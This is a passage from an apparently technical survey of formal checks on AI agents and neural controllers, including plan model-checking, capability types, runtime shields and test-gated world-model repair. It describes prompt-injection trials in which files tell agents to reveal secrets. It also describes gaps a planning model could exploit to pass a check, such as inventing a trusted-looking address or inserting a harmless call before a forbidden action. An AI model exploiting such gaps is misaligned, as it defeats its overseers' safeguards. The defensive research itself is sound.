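CaMeLoT turns the plan into a finite-state machine, which lists the points a run can reach and the possible moves between them. It also gives every value one of four provenance marks. In order of increasing risk, they are "trusted", "user", "untrusted" and "output of the isolated model" (CaMeL's second language model). As in SPA, a value computed from several others takes the riskiest mark among them. A value with either of the two riskiest marks counts as tainted.

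| State | Tool call | What CaMeLoT records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Nothing yet |
| 1 | `read_channel_messages` | `messages` is untrusted |
| 2 | `extract` | `email` is output of the isolated model |
| 3 | `send_direct_message` | The recipient is tainted |
| End | None | The plan has finished |

The safety rule is that the agent must never message an untrusted recipient. As a formula, it is:

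always (call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

A model checker is a program that tests such a formula against every state a machine can reach. CaMeLoT uses one called nuXmv. In state 3, the plan sends a message to an untrusted recipient, so the rule fails. nuXmv returns a counterexample, the sequence of states that leads to the failure. CaMeLoT rewrites the counterexample in plain language and sends it to the planning model with a request to repair the plan. This cycle takes place before any tool runs, and it repeats until a plan passes or CaMeLoT reaches the repair limit.

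A good repair would take Bob's address from a trusted source. If the address appears only in the channel, no plan can satisfy both the request and the rule. The feedback could also lead to a bad repair, because CaMeLoT treats any text the planning model writes directly into the plan as trusted. If the model invented an address for Bob and wrote it into the third line, the plan would pass the check.

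The machine contains both routes of a branch. At a loop, it can either go another round or leave, so a few states cover any number of rounds. But the machine leaves out the conditions that determine which route a run takes. CaMeLoT therefore couldn't prove that the car never runs `go()` while `pedestrian` is true, because its machine would contain a route to `go()` whatever the detector reported. That proof needs a checker that tracks the values of the symbols, such as the one described earlier for logical formulas.

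### Rules about what must happen later

CaMeLoT writes its rules in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Two of its operators matter most here:

- "Always p" means that p is true in every state on every route.
- "Eventually p" means that every route reaches a state in which p is true.

Nikolaou and colleagues apply them to an agent that helps a security team respond to attacks on its computers. One rule says that if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve the ticket or escalate it to specialists:

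always (create_ticket ⇒ eventually (resolve or escalate))

Suppose a plan opens a ticket, isolates an infected computer from the network, and ends without resolving the ticket. Checking each step as it runs finds nothing wrong, because the agent could still resolve the ticket later. A check at the end of the run could find the open ticket, but only after the other actions had taken effect. The model checker examines the complete plan, so it can establish before the run that the ticket will still be open at the end.

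The researchers tested seven rules for this agent. They wrote one safe plan and altered it by hand to produce seven unsafe ones, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This result was largely predictable, because the researchers chose rules beyond what CaMeL can express, and the simplified version tracked only tainted values.

Most of these rules also don't require a proof in advance. Four of them concern order, such as confirming which computer is infected before isolating it. A run-time check could enforce these by keeping a list of earlier calls. Only the ticket rule and a rule that the agent must eventually isolate the computer concern the future.

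In a further test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans itself, from four requests designed to produce bad plans. In one, the user said time was short and told the agent to skip the approval step. CaMeLoT caught all four bad plans, and the simplified CaMeL caught none.

### What a plan can't reveal in advance

Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the tools in AgentDojo as rules to check before the plan runs. The other six depend on facts that don't exist until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. CaMeLoT therefore keeps CaMeL's run-time checks and adds its own stage before them.

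To compare the two sets of checks, the researchers ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any attacks:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems allowed the plan, and it worked | 42 |
| Both systems blocked the plan | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT's checks let the task succeed | 9 |
| Only CaMeL's checks let the task succeed | 7 |
| The task failed under both systems because the plan was wrong | 22 |

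Excluding the 22 faulty plans, CaMeL and CaMeLoT disagreed on 16 of 75 tasks. The nine plans that only CaMeLoT allowed aren't a danger in practice, because CaMeL's checks still run afterwards. CaMeLoT blocked the other seven, which CaMeL allowed, so those tasks would not get done. CaMeLoT treats a value as tainted if it can't tell from the plan whether the value is trustworthy. For example, the description of a calendar event is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but CaMeLoT can't establish this before the agent opens the event.

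CaMeL's checks alone let 49 tasks succeed (42 + 7), so using both sets of checks would reduce this to 42. Some of the seven might succeed with repairs, which the researchers had switched off except for code that CaMeLoT doesn't support. When both systems blocked a plan, CaMeLoT did so before any tool had run. The test contained no attacks, so it doesn't measure how much protection either system gives.

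### Types as proofs

CaMeLoT has to build and check a new machine for every plan, whereas a type system gives a guarantee about every program that the compiler accepts. A type is a kind of value, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and the compiler rejects code that uses a value of the wrong type.

Types can also express safety rules. For the car, a designer could define a type called `Permit` and make `go` require a permit as its input. The language lets only one function create permits, and that function returns one only if `pedestrian` and `red_light` are both false. The compiler then rejects any program that calls `go` without this check, however many branches the program has.

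In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) use this technique for an agent that compiles bibliographies. The function that writes to the file accepts only records of type `Trusted`, and the agent can get such a record only by fetching it from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can sort and filter records freely, but it can't write an invented one to the file. They also state the general principle that if a language guarantees a property for every well-typed program, and all of the agent's code must pass the type check before it runs, then the whole system has that property.

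A permit for the car could still become out of date if the program stored it while the road was clear and used it a minute later, when the light was red. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TACIT, that can limit how long a program keeps such a value. It uses an experimental feature of the programming language Scala to track capabilities, which are values a program must hold before it can do something, such as open a folder or use the network. The type of each function records which capabilities the function can use, and the compiler rejects code that would carry a capability out of the block of code that received it. A permit could therefore not outlast its block, but the block would also have to be short enough that the road doesn't change while it runs.

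TACIT uses the same tracking to protect secret data. It puts the data in a container called `Classified`, and a program can only work on the contents by passing a function to the container. The compiler accepts the function only if it uses no capabilities, as in the first of these lines:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)                // accepted
secret.map(text => { network.send(text); text })    // rejected
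```

The first line produces another `Classified` container. If the agent prints it, the model that controls the agent receives only `Classified(****)`, while the actual text appears on the user's screen. The model can therefore write a program that summarises a secret contract without receiving the contract. A separate, trusted model writes the summary, which also stays in a container.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords and access keys. They ran 131 trials with each of two models. In 120 of them, the files contained injected instructions to reveal the secrets. In the other 11, the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to have authority to receive them.

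| Model | Trials without a leak, with `Classified` | Trials without a leak, with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the types, whether secrets leaked depended on the model. MiniMax M2.5 revealed them in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them. With the types, neither model leaked anything. The researchers built this benchmark to test the kind of leak that the types rule out, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the implementation works. One attack succeeded on AgentDojo, which also includes attacks with other goals.

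The types had little effect on performance in ordinary tasks. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, three models' success rates were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

### Checking code in the middle of a run

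An agent often can't plan everything in advance, because its next step depends on what it has just found. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies type checking to code that a model writes while the program is running. The developer leaves a gap in the program and states the type of value that belongs there. When the program reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks this code against the surrounding program before any of it runs. If the check fails, the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again.

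In one example, an account holds 100, and a program prompts a model to write code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a whole number. The model's code subtracts 50 correctly but returns a sentence about the balance instead of a number. The compiler rejects the code before it runs, so the account still holds 100. A system that found the mistake only on reaching the faulty line would already have subtracted the money, and a second attempt might subtract it again. The compiler can't detect every problem, so code that passes the check can still fail halfway, for example if a website stops responding between two steps.

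On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that models wrote. On τ²-bench, LACUNA with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, compared with 90.0% for ordinary tool calls, although the paper describes the two results as "on par". TACIT showed no such loss, but the two studies used different models and LACUNA's test included more domains. On telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of the Scala code that the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote.

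Zhao and colleagues also tested LACUNA against AgentDojo's attacks. Of 949 attempts, seven succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini. They explain that the types can't stop an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs. For example, an agent that must send email has that capability, so an attacker may be able to change the message or the recipient.

In the paper's words, "well-typed is not correct," because a program can pass the type check and still call the wrong tool or calculate the wrong answer. For the car, the compiler would accept a permit function that requires only one of the two symbols to be false, even though the rule requires both. The types still make such an error easier to find, because a reviewer has to read only that function to learn when the car may go.

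### Invariants for systems that keep moving

A short plan has a limited number of states, but a car's position and speed can take infinitely many values. The car's controller also makes a new decision many times a second for as long as the car is on, so it has no last step. A proof about such a system needs a condition that is true at the start and that each step preserves.

Suppose a car must stop before a line. Let d be its distance from the line, v its speed, and b the rate at which its brakes slow it down. The safety rule is that d must not fall below zero. This rule alone is too weak for a proof, because a car travelling at 50 km/h one metre from the line satisfies it but can no longer stop in time.

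A stronger condition is that the car has enough room to brake, ignoring the driver's or the computer's reaction time:

v² / (2b) ≤ d

If b is 7 metres per second squared, a car at 50 km/h needs about 13.8 metres to stop. While the car brakes fully, its remaining braking distance shrinks by exactly as much as its distance from the line. So if the condition is true when the car starts to brake, it stays true until the car stops.

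This condition is an inductive invariant. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, define one as a set of states that meets three requirements:

- It includes every state in which the system can start.
- It includes no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, the controller's next action leads to another state in the set.

The system starts inside the set, and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. To make the requirements easier for software to check, Zhu and colleagues describe the set by a function E that is zero or negative inside the set and positive in every unsafe state. The third requirement then follows if E never increases from one step to the next. For the car, E = v² / (2b) − d, which is positive once the car has crossed the line and stays constant while the car brakes.

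Their main example is a neural network that keeps a pendulum balanced upright, as a Segway does with its rider. The network receives the pendulum's angle η and its angular velocity ω, and outputs a push. Proving something about such a network over unlimited time was too difficult for the verification tools they tried. They therefore searched for a much simpler program that acts like the network:

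P(η, ω) = −12.05η − 5.87ω

This program pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it is moving. A solver looks for a function E that meets the requirements for this program. If it finds none, the method tries a smaller range of starting states. It then finds further programs for the states it hasn't covered and joins them with `if` statements. When the researchers limited the pendulum's angle to 23 degrees, they needed three programs.

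### A shield for a neural controller

The proof applies to the simple program, but the network usually performs better. In a simulated driving task, the network with its safety mechanism reached a steady course in 146 steps on average, while the simple program took 514. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the network control the system and use the simple program as a shield, a verified controller that takes over when the network would leave the safe states. At each step:

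1. The network proposes an action.
2. The shield predicts the next state from equations that describe how the system moves.
3. If the predicted state is inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the simple program chooses the action, and the proof guarantees that this action keeps the system inside the invariant.

The car's braking rule could work the same way. The network could accelerate or steer as long as the car would still have room to stop after the next step. If an action would leave too little room, the shield would brake instead. Nobody would have to prove anything about the network itself, because the shield checks each action the network proposes.

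Zhu and colleagues tested a pendulum that had to stay within 30 degrees of upright, with a similar limit on its angular velocity. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the network alone entered an unsafe state 41 times, and the network with the shield never did. The shield overrode the network in 414 of the 5 million decisions.

They also tested 15 control tasks, including keeping a car in its lane. The network alone broke the safety rule in eight of them, and the shield prevented every violation. The shield increased running time by 2% to 21%, although the paper's introduction reports an increase of less than a few percent. The largest increase came from an oscillator whose network kept bringing it back to the edge of the safe region. The shield intervened 93,703 times in that task, and about a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary. All the tests ran in simulation, so they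 couldn't reveal differences between the equations and a real machine.

### From the network to the whole program

A shield treats the network's outputs as suggestions. If the network is small enough, engineers can instead prove a property of the network and use it in a proof about the whole program. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler for this purpose.

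The two proofs use different terms. A rule about a car is written in metres, but the network's inputs are rescaled numbers with no obvious meaning. Daggitt and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. In their example, the software converts positions between −4 and 4 metres to numbers between 0 and 1, so 1 metre becomes 0.625. An engineer who wrote the rule directly in the network's numbers could convert it incorrectly, and the verifier would then prove the wrong rule.

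With Vehicle, the engineer writes the rule once, in metres, together with the conversion. The complete proof has three parts:

1. A network verifier called Marabou proves that the network obeys the converted rule.
2. Vehicle connects this result to the original rule in metres.
3. In Agda, software that checks proofs written by people, an engineer proves that any controller that obeys the rule in metres makes the whole program safe.

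The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind that pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's position, and the network uses the two latest readings to adjust the car's sideways velocity. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road, provided the wind speed changes by no more than 1 per time step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

This theorem places one condition on the network. When the current reading x and the previous reading y are both within 3.25 metres of the middle of the road, the network's output must be less than 1.25 away from y − 2x. For example, if the car was at 0.5 metres and is now at 1 metre, y − 2x is −1.5, so the output must steer the car back towards the middle.

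A short calculation explains these numbers. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the car's positions at three successive steps, v₀ and v₁ its sideways velocities, and w₁ and w₂ the wind speeds. Let e₀ and e₁ be the sensor errors, so that y = p₀ + e₀ and x = p₁ + e₁. The network's output is y − 2x + δ, where δ is less than 1.25 in size. The car then moves as follows:

p₁ = p₀ + v₀ + w₁

v₁ = v₀ + y − 2x + δ

p₂ = p₁ + v₁ + w₂

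Combining these equations gives:

p₂ = (w₂ − w₁) + e₀ − 2e₁ + δ

The earlier positions and velocities have cancelled out. Of the remaining terms, the change in wind contributes at most 1 metre, the two sensor errors at most 0.25 and 0.5, and δ less than 1.25. The car is therefore less than 3 metres from the middle of the 6-metre-wide road, so it is still on the road. Its next sensor reading must be within 3.25 metres of the middle, so the network's rule applies again and the argument repeats for every later step. Being on the road is part of an inductive invariant, just as having room to brake was in the earlier example.

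The third part of the proof holds for any controller that obeys the rule, so engineers who retrain the network only have to verify that the new one obeys it. Daggitt and colleagues designed Vehicle so that the complete proof fails if someone changes the network's file after verification. Vehicle can also turn the rule into a training penalty, but like the semantic loss, this penalty doesn't replace the verifier.

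Daggitt and colleagues describe the car as a toy scenario. Its network has two inputs, both with a clear meaning in metres. For a network that takes camera images, Vehicle doesn't solve the problem described earlier for stop signs, which is that nobody can state the rule in pixels. It also can't verify any property that Marabou can't.

### What the proofs take for granted

Every proof in this section depends on the meanings of its symbols, so it doesn't protect against a reasoning shortcut like the one in the ambulance example. Symbols in software can be just as misleading. One of CaMeLoT's rules is described as "Human approval before strong action", but its formula only requires that the plan has called the tool that requests approval. The safe plan in the paper requests approval and isolates the computer on the next line, without checking the answer. Unless the tool itself stops the plan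 after a refusal, the agent will isolate the computer even if the security team says no. Similarly, TACIT protects only files in folders that someone has marked as secret. If a user keeps a password in an ordinary notes file, the agent can read it as plain text.

A proof also relies on a model of the environment. The braking rule assumed that the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second squared. On ice, this might fall to 2, and the car would then need about 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 13.8, so the shield would brake far too late. The crosswind proof has no margin. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres instead of 0.25, the calculation only guarantees that the car stays within 3.15 metres of the middle, a limit that lies beyond the edge of the road. The example also assumes that the car can reach any sideways velocity, however strong the wind.

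Engineers can make a new proof when the environment changes, but only if they know about the change. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in another balancing task by 0.15 metres and computed a new shield in about four minutes, but they had to supply the new length because the method could not detect it. A software agent's environment includes its tools. TACIT's guarantee doesn't cover external programs that the agent starts, and it assumes that the trusted model keeps no record of secret text between calls.

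Finally, someone has to write the rule that the software proves, and translating ordinary language into formal rules is difficult. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They consider the evidence for most of their survey's main findings very uncertain, because each of these depends on one or two studies.

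Nikolaou and colleagues reduce the risk by restricting what the model can write. The model reads the user's request and chooses from ten fixed kinds of requirement, such as "this action must happen before that one", and ordinary code then produces the formula. Every formula was valid, but the model didn't identify exactly the required actions in 12 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In three of those 12, the action was needed only under some condition, and the researchers accepted the model's version.

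Even an accurate translation of a rule can fail to enforce its purpose. Another of CaMeLoT's rules forbids the agent from isolating a computer immediately after scanning an email's attachments. The rule is probably meant to make the agent examine the scan result first. But the formula only forbids isolation as the next step, so a planning model that receives the counterexample could insert any harmless call between the two. The repaired plan would then pass the check even if the agent never examined the result.

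## Limiting what an update may change

A proof or test result applies to the version of the system that engineers examined, and most systems change after that. In the stop-rule car, a developer can change the rule, the program that carries it out, or the perception model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The conditions of use can also change, such as when the car moves to a city with snow.

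An explicit program makes these changes easy to tell apart because engineers can compare two versions of a rule line by line. Comparing two sets of weights shows them little about how the network's behaviour differs. However, a change to one part can invalidate the evidence for another part, even if the other part's files stay the same.

| What changes | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to collect again |
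|---|---|---|
| The rule, as when the ambulance may pass red lights | Accuracy of each symbol on labelled images | Proofs and stub tests for the old rule; any trust in the symbols that came only from correct stop-or-go decisions |
| The program, under the same rule | Accuracy of each symbol, if the program calls the perception model in the same way | Proofs and stub tests of the old program; results for the whole system |
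| The perception weights | Proofs and stub tests of how the program responds to given symbol values | Accuracy of each symbol; checks for reasoning shortcuts; thresholds; results for the whole system |
| The conditions of use | Proofs and stub tests that mention only symbols | Accuracy of each symbol on the new images; proofs that assume a braking rate or sensor error; results for the whole system |

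Suppose an update changes the perception weights, and the new detector gives people at dusk a probability of 0.45, down from 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, `pedestrian` is now false and the car drives on, even if the new detector is more accurate on average. The proof that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true remains valid, but it no longer covers these people. If the new detector was trained only on stop-or-go decisions, it could also have learned a reasoning shortcut.

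A new rule can preserve an old guarantee if it only adds restrictions. A car that must also stop for cyclists still never drives while `pedestrian` or `red_light` is true. The ambulance's rule removes a restriction, so the old guarantee doesn't carry over.

### Training a controller behind a shield

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trying actions and adjusting towards those with better results. It changes thousands of times during training and may try dangerous actions along the way. Zhu and colleagues built their shields for the pendulum after training, so the shields gave no protection during it.

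Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, describe REVEL, a method that keeps a safety proof in force throughout training. Its controller combines a neural network f, a shield g and an inductive invariant φ, the set of states that proves the shield safe. In state s, the combined controller h chooses:

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

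P#(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow action a in the worst case, and every one of them must be inside the invariant.

Suppose the car that must stop before a line has brakes that slow it by at least 6 metres per second squared. At 18 metres per second, it needs at most 18² / (2 × 6) = 27 metres to stop. The network proposes holding this speed for half a second. If the line is 40 metres away, the car will have 31 metres left, so the shield allows the action. If the line is 35 metres away, only 26 metres would remain, so the shield brakes instead.

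Training changes only f, and the safety of h depends only on g and φ. A worse network may make the shield intervene more often, but it can't take the car out of the invariant. REVEL therefore never verifies the network. Leading tools couldn't verify any network from the experiments within half an hour.

REVEL begins with a shield and a proof that engineers supply, then repeats three steps:

1. Lift: train the network to imitate the current shield, so that learning starts from safe behaviour.
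2. Update: adjust the network's weights in small steps that reduce its expected cost, leaving the shield and invariant fixed.
3. Project: search for a new shield that acts as much like the improved network as possible, together with an invariant that proves the new shield safe.

The last step matters because a cautious shield restricts what the network can learn. If the first shield brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 54 metres to stop from 18 metres per second and must intervene early. A shield that brakes at 6 needs 27 metres, so the network can approach the line faster. A shield that relied on braking at 8 would need only about 20 metres, but it has no safety proof because the brakes may deliver only 6.

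To keep shields simple enough for practical proofs, REVEL divides the possible states into regions and applies one linear formula in each. During the search, it splits a region in two and fits a formula to the network's behaviour in each half. To do this, it first finds a range of coefficients around the current formula and proves that every formula in that range is safe. It then adjusts the coefficients towards the network's behaviour, moving them back into the range if they leave it, and computes a new range for the next adjustment.

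The proofs use abstract interpretation, a technique that tracks ranges of values instead of single states. The ranges cover every state the system can reach, but may also include some it can't. The method may therefore reject a safe shield, but it won't accept an unsafe one as long as the worst-case model is right.

Anderson and colleagues also derive a bound on how much worse the shields are than the best possible one. Averaged over T rounds, the expected extra cost is at most of the order of

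σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

Here σ measures the noise in the training signal, ε the error in finding the new shield, β the sampling bias, L how sharply the cost can change, and ζ the probability that the shield acts. The last term is included because the network learns nothing useful from steps where the shield chose the action. The derivation assumes, among other simplifications, that the cost function is convex.

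### What REVEL achieved and what followed

The researchers tested REVEL in 2020 on ten simulated control tasks, comparing it with DDPG and CPO. DDPG is a standard learning method, to which they added a penalty for unsafe states. CPO is designed for safe learning but doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case. Both methods broke the safety rule during training in eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum task, DDPG averaged 92 violations per training run and CPO averaged 9,906.

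REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better in seven tasks. It beat a version of itself that kept its shield fixed in four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In one task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The cars trained with DDPG and CPO crashed. The car with the updated shield closed the gap faster and braked later than the car with the fixed shield, and it didn't crash.

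The proofs took most of the computing time. In eight tasks, shield updates took an average of 87% of REVEL's training time. In the slowest of these, shield updates took about seven hours and network updates took 16 minutes. The other two tasks had simpler safety rules, and their shield updates took less than two minutes.

Like the proof of the braking rule, REVEL's guarantee depends on a fixed model of the environment, which the researchers built by hand for each task. REVEL cannot detect changes in the real environment, such as brake wear. Anderson and colleagues list updating the model as future work.

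Researchers have since approached these problems from several directions. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, present Aegis, which builds cheaper shields for networks that have already finished training. For a quadcopter with tilt η and angular velocity ω, its shield first calculates a safe command:

κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

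If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the shield sends κ instead. The shields of Zhu and colleagues added 2.2 times as much running time and 3.9 times as much memory as those of Aegis, and they intervened 1.5 times as often.

Aegis needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it can protect a network whose weights the developer can't read. But it sets the threshold, 0.59 here, to minimise unnecessary interventions on one particular network. If the developer replaces that network, the shield may interrupt the new one far more often. The safety claim applies to the new network only if it holds for every command within 0.59 of κ, including commands the old network never gave.

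Some recent tools never update the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the shield once, before training, and uses it at every step to remove unsafe actions from the learner's choices. In a grid world with lava, unshielded agents learned to do the task reasonably well but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. Using a fixed shield is simpler than REVEL's approach, but the shield can't adapt to what the network learns.

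Another method, VELM, addresses the limits of a fixed model by learning equations for the environment and building a shield from them, according to *Learning to Undo* (2025). The same paper notes that this becomes difficult in large or highly random environments. With VELM, the proof also depends on whether the learned equations are right. Research continues on shields that can change and remain verified, including *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) and *VESPA* (2026).

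### Accepting a repair because it passes a test

REVEL can prove each new shield safe because it has equations for the environment. No such equations exist for a shopping website or a text adventure, but a developer can instead require every update to perform better on recorded data.

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of gate to executable world models, which are programs an agent uses to predict what its actions will do. A language model writes one program for each environment from records of actions and the text that followed them. The program keeps its own record of the current situation, called a belief, because the text rarely describes everything. For instance, the contents of a closed drawer don't appear in the text until someone opens the drawer.

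Each program has to provide five functions. In a maze game, they do the following:

| Function | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `parse_observation` | Extract the goal, the player's position and the nearby walls from the game's text |
| `init_belief` | Create an empty belief |
| `correct_belief` | Update the belief from the text that the game actually returned |
| `predict_belief` | Work out the new position after a move, unless a wall blocks it |
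| `readout_observation` | Write the text that the game should return next |

This division distinguishes a wrong rule from wrong wording. If `predict_belief` moves the player through a wall, the model of the game is wrong. If the position is right but `readout_observation` describes the walls in different words than the game uses, only the text is wrong.

To repair a program, PatchWorld replays validation data, which are recorded games that it didn't use to write the first version. It compares each prediction with what really happened and collects the errors. A language model receives the program, a summary of the errors and 16 of the most serious ones, and returns a complete replacement. PatchWorld generates several candidates and gives each a score:

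score = Σ (1 + σ(e)/4)

The sum covers all errors e, and σ(e) is a severity rank. A candidate that fails to load receives a large penalty. PatchWorld accepts the best candidate only if it scores lower than the current program, or has the same score and fewer errors. It stops when no candidate passes, no errors remain or it has used all 15 rounds.

In one maze, the first program ended the game whenever the text contained the word "Success". The opening instructions included that word in an example, so after the player moved right, the program wrongly predicted that the game was over or left out the walls. The accepted repair made the test for "Success" stricter and kept the wall information when a wall blocked a move. This reduced validation errors from 127 to 109.

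However, the gate checks only the total, so a repair that corrects 30 predictions and breaks 12 others counts as removing 18 errors. If some predictions matter more than others, the developer needs a separate list of cases that must stay correct after every repair. The errors in the prompt also come from the same data used to decide whether to accept the repair, so after the first round these data are no longer an independent test. Bai and colleagues keep a separate test set for the final results.

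Repairs with the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B reduced validation errors over seven environments from 17,510 to 3,741, or by 78.6%. Repairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash reduced them by only 11.8%. No program reached zero errors with any model.

### Better predictions and better decisions

Bai and colleagues then let an agent use the programs to choose actions. At each step, the agent considered up to eight actions, a world model predicted the result of each, and a language model chose one. The agent succeeded in 76.4% of tasks with PatchWorld's programs and 75.7% when a language model made the predictions. This difference is within the variation between runs, but PatchWorld's predictions required no language model calls, which saved about 64,000 tokens per task. An agent with no world model succeeded in 74.4% of tasks, so the programs mainly reduced the language model use needed to look ahead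 and improved success only slightly, if at all.

Repairs did help on average. In another version of PatchWorld, removing the repair loop reduced success from 72.9% to 65.0%. This version also stored exact texts from the training data and returned them when the same situation came up. The stored texts made its predictions more accurate, raising a measure of word overlap with the real text from 0.57 to 0.69, but its success rate was 3.5 percentage points lower with them than without them.

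The 3.5-point drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 2.4 points come from the maze game, where success fell from 100% to 83.3%. The dataset contains 26 mazes, and a fifth of them were for testing, so the difference may be a single maze. Clearer evidence comes from a neural network trained to predict the text, which had the highest word overlap, at 0.85, but agents that relied on it succeeded in only 63.5% of tasks.

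Predictions help an agent choose well only if they distinguish good actions from bad ones. The published program for AlfWorld, a simulated household, predicts that any attempt to take an object will work, even if the object isn't there, so it can't help the agent avoid impossible attempts. Its comments describe its output as "a generic success message for now". The agent succeeded in 6.0% of AlfWorld tasks with this kind of program and 17.5% with no world model, though other causes may have contributed to the difference.

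This kind of fault is easier to find in a readable program, but someone has to read it. The program for BabyAI, a game about moving between objects in a room, includes the comment that moving forward doesn't change the objects' positions. The program therefore leaves the distances to the objects unchanged, although the game measures them from the player. Bai and colleagues warn that such programs can appear interpretable while containing wrong rules, and recommend against treating them as trusted simulators.

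In *Mind-Studio*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also measured prediction accuracy and task success separately, using Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game with ropes and ladders, their program predicted the player's exact position for 48.7% of the chosen actions, but the agent still reached five of eight goals. They tried feeding prediction errors back to the language model to improve the program, but left this step out of the main experiments because the gains were inconsistent between models and didn't justify the time.

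### A game model that passes its test and loses

A gate can also let through a serious fault in a model that makes no errors on the test data. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this with games whose rules a language model writes as code. A planner uses the code to simulate possible continuations and chooses the most promising move. The language model revises the code until it correctly predicts every move in about 40 randomly played games.

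The main test used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves. This rule decided only 2.5% of games between random players, because they usually lose a general early. Players who plan ahead protect their generals, so their games reached the limit more often (27.5% and 43% in two measurements).

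A model that leaves out the rule can pass the gate if none of the random games depends on it. Aguilar Martín first measured the effect of this omission with a hand-written model that lacked only this rule. The model agreed with the true game on at least 98% of the positions that the planner visited. But a player using it won 40.4% of games against an opponent with the right rules, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both players had the right rules. The comparison covered 4,800 games and showed a loss of 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 11.7).

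The missing rule affects few positions but many decisions. Suppose that at move 90 the agent has one piece fewer than its opponent. Under the real rules, it will lose at move 100 unless it captures something, so it should attack. The faulty model predicts a draw, so the agent may choose to wait. The model can predict the next nine moves correctly and still lead the agent to lose, because it gets the final result wrong. An average over all positions hides this error among thousands of correct predictions.

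Language models produced the same fault. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4-mini write the game 20 times from rules that left out the piece count. Nine versions passed the gate, but play based on each of them was worse than play based on the true rules, by 15.4 points on average. In ten of the other runs, the random games included a case that depended on the missing rule, and none of those versions passed. With the complete rules, all 20 versions passed and the average loss was 2.4 points.

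The chance of missing a rule depends on how often the test data trigger it. If a rule affects a share r of random games, then N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the play cost, the loss in win rate when the model lacks the rule:

danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

For r = 0.0253 and 40 games, the chance of missing the rule is about 36%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take about 180 games. The same calculation applies to recorded data for a car. If a dangerous situation occurs in one trip out of 1,000, a replay of 1,000 independent trips has a 37% chance of omitting it.

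Random tests worked well for small games with complete rules. For noughts and crosses, Aguilar Martín compared an accepted program with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play. Bai and colleagues also reduce the problem by recording their data with a capable agent instead of random actions. But an agent given a new world model may act differently and reach situations missing from the recorded data.

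### Finding the fault without being able to repair it

The obvious remedy is to test the model on games between good players. This helped in a second game, Beacon, where players have to work out hidden information. Aguilar Martín built a model that does this wrongly in a situation that random players almost never reach. The model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with one played by a trusted planner, the gate found four errors and rejected the model. But the planner needs a correct model of the game, which developers may not have.

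Even after the fault was found, the language model couldn't always repair it. Aguilar Martín gave two GPT-5.4 models examples of the missing rule in the chess-like game. With 54 examples from real games and 12 rounds of revision, neither model added the rule, and the code predicted 95.9% of the test moves correctly. With 120 artificial examples, most of which couldn't arise in play, the larger model's accuracy fell to 0.4%. When Aguilar Martín stated the rule in words, the model encoded it correctly on the first attempt.

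Each kind of repair had only one run, and other models may do better. Still, the result suggests that a test-gated update needs a person who can explain what the failed tests have in common. If a car's recorded trips show longer stopping distances on some mornings, telling the model about ice may work better than adding more trips.

### Can a system adapt and keep its invariants?

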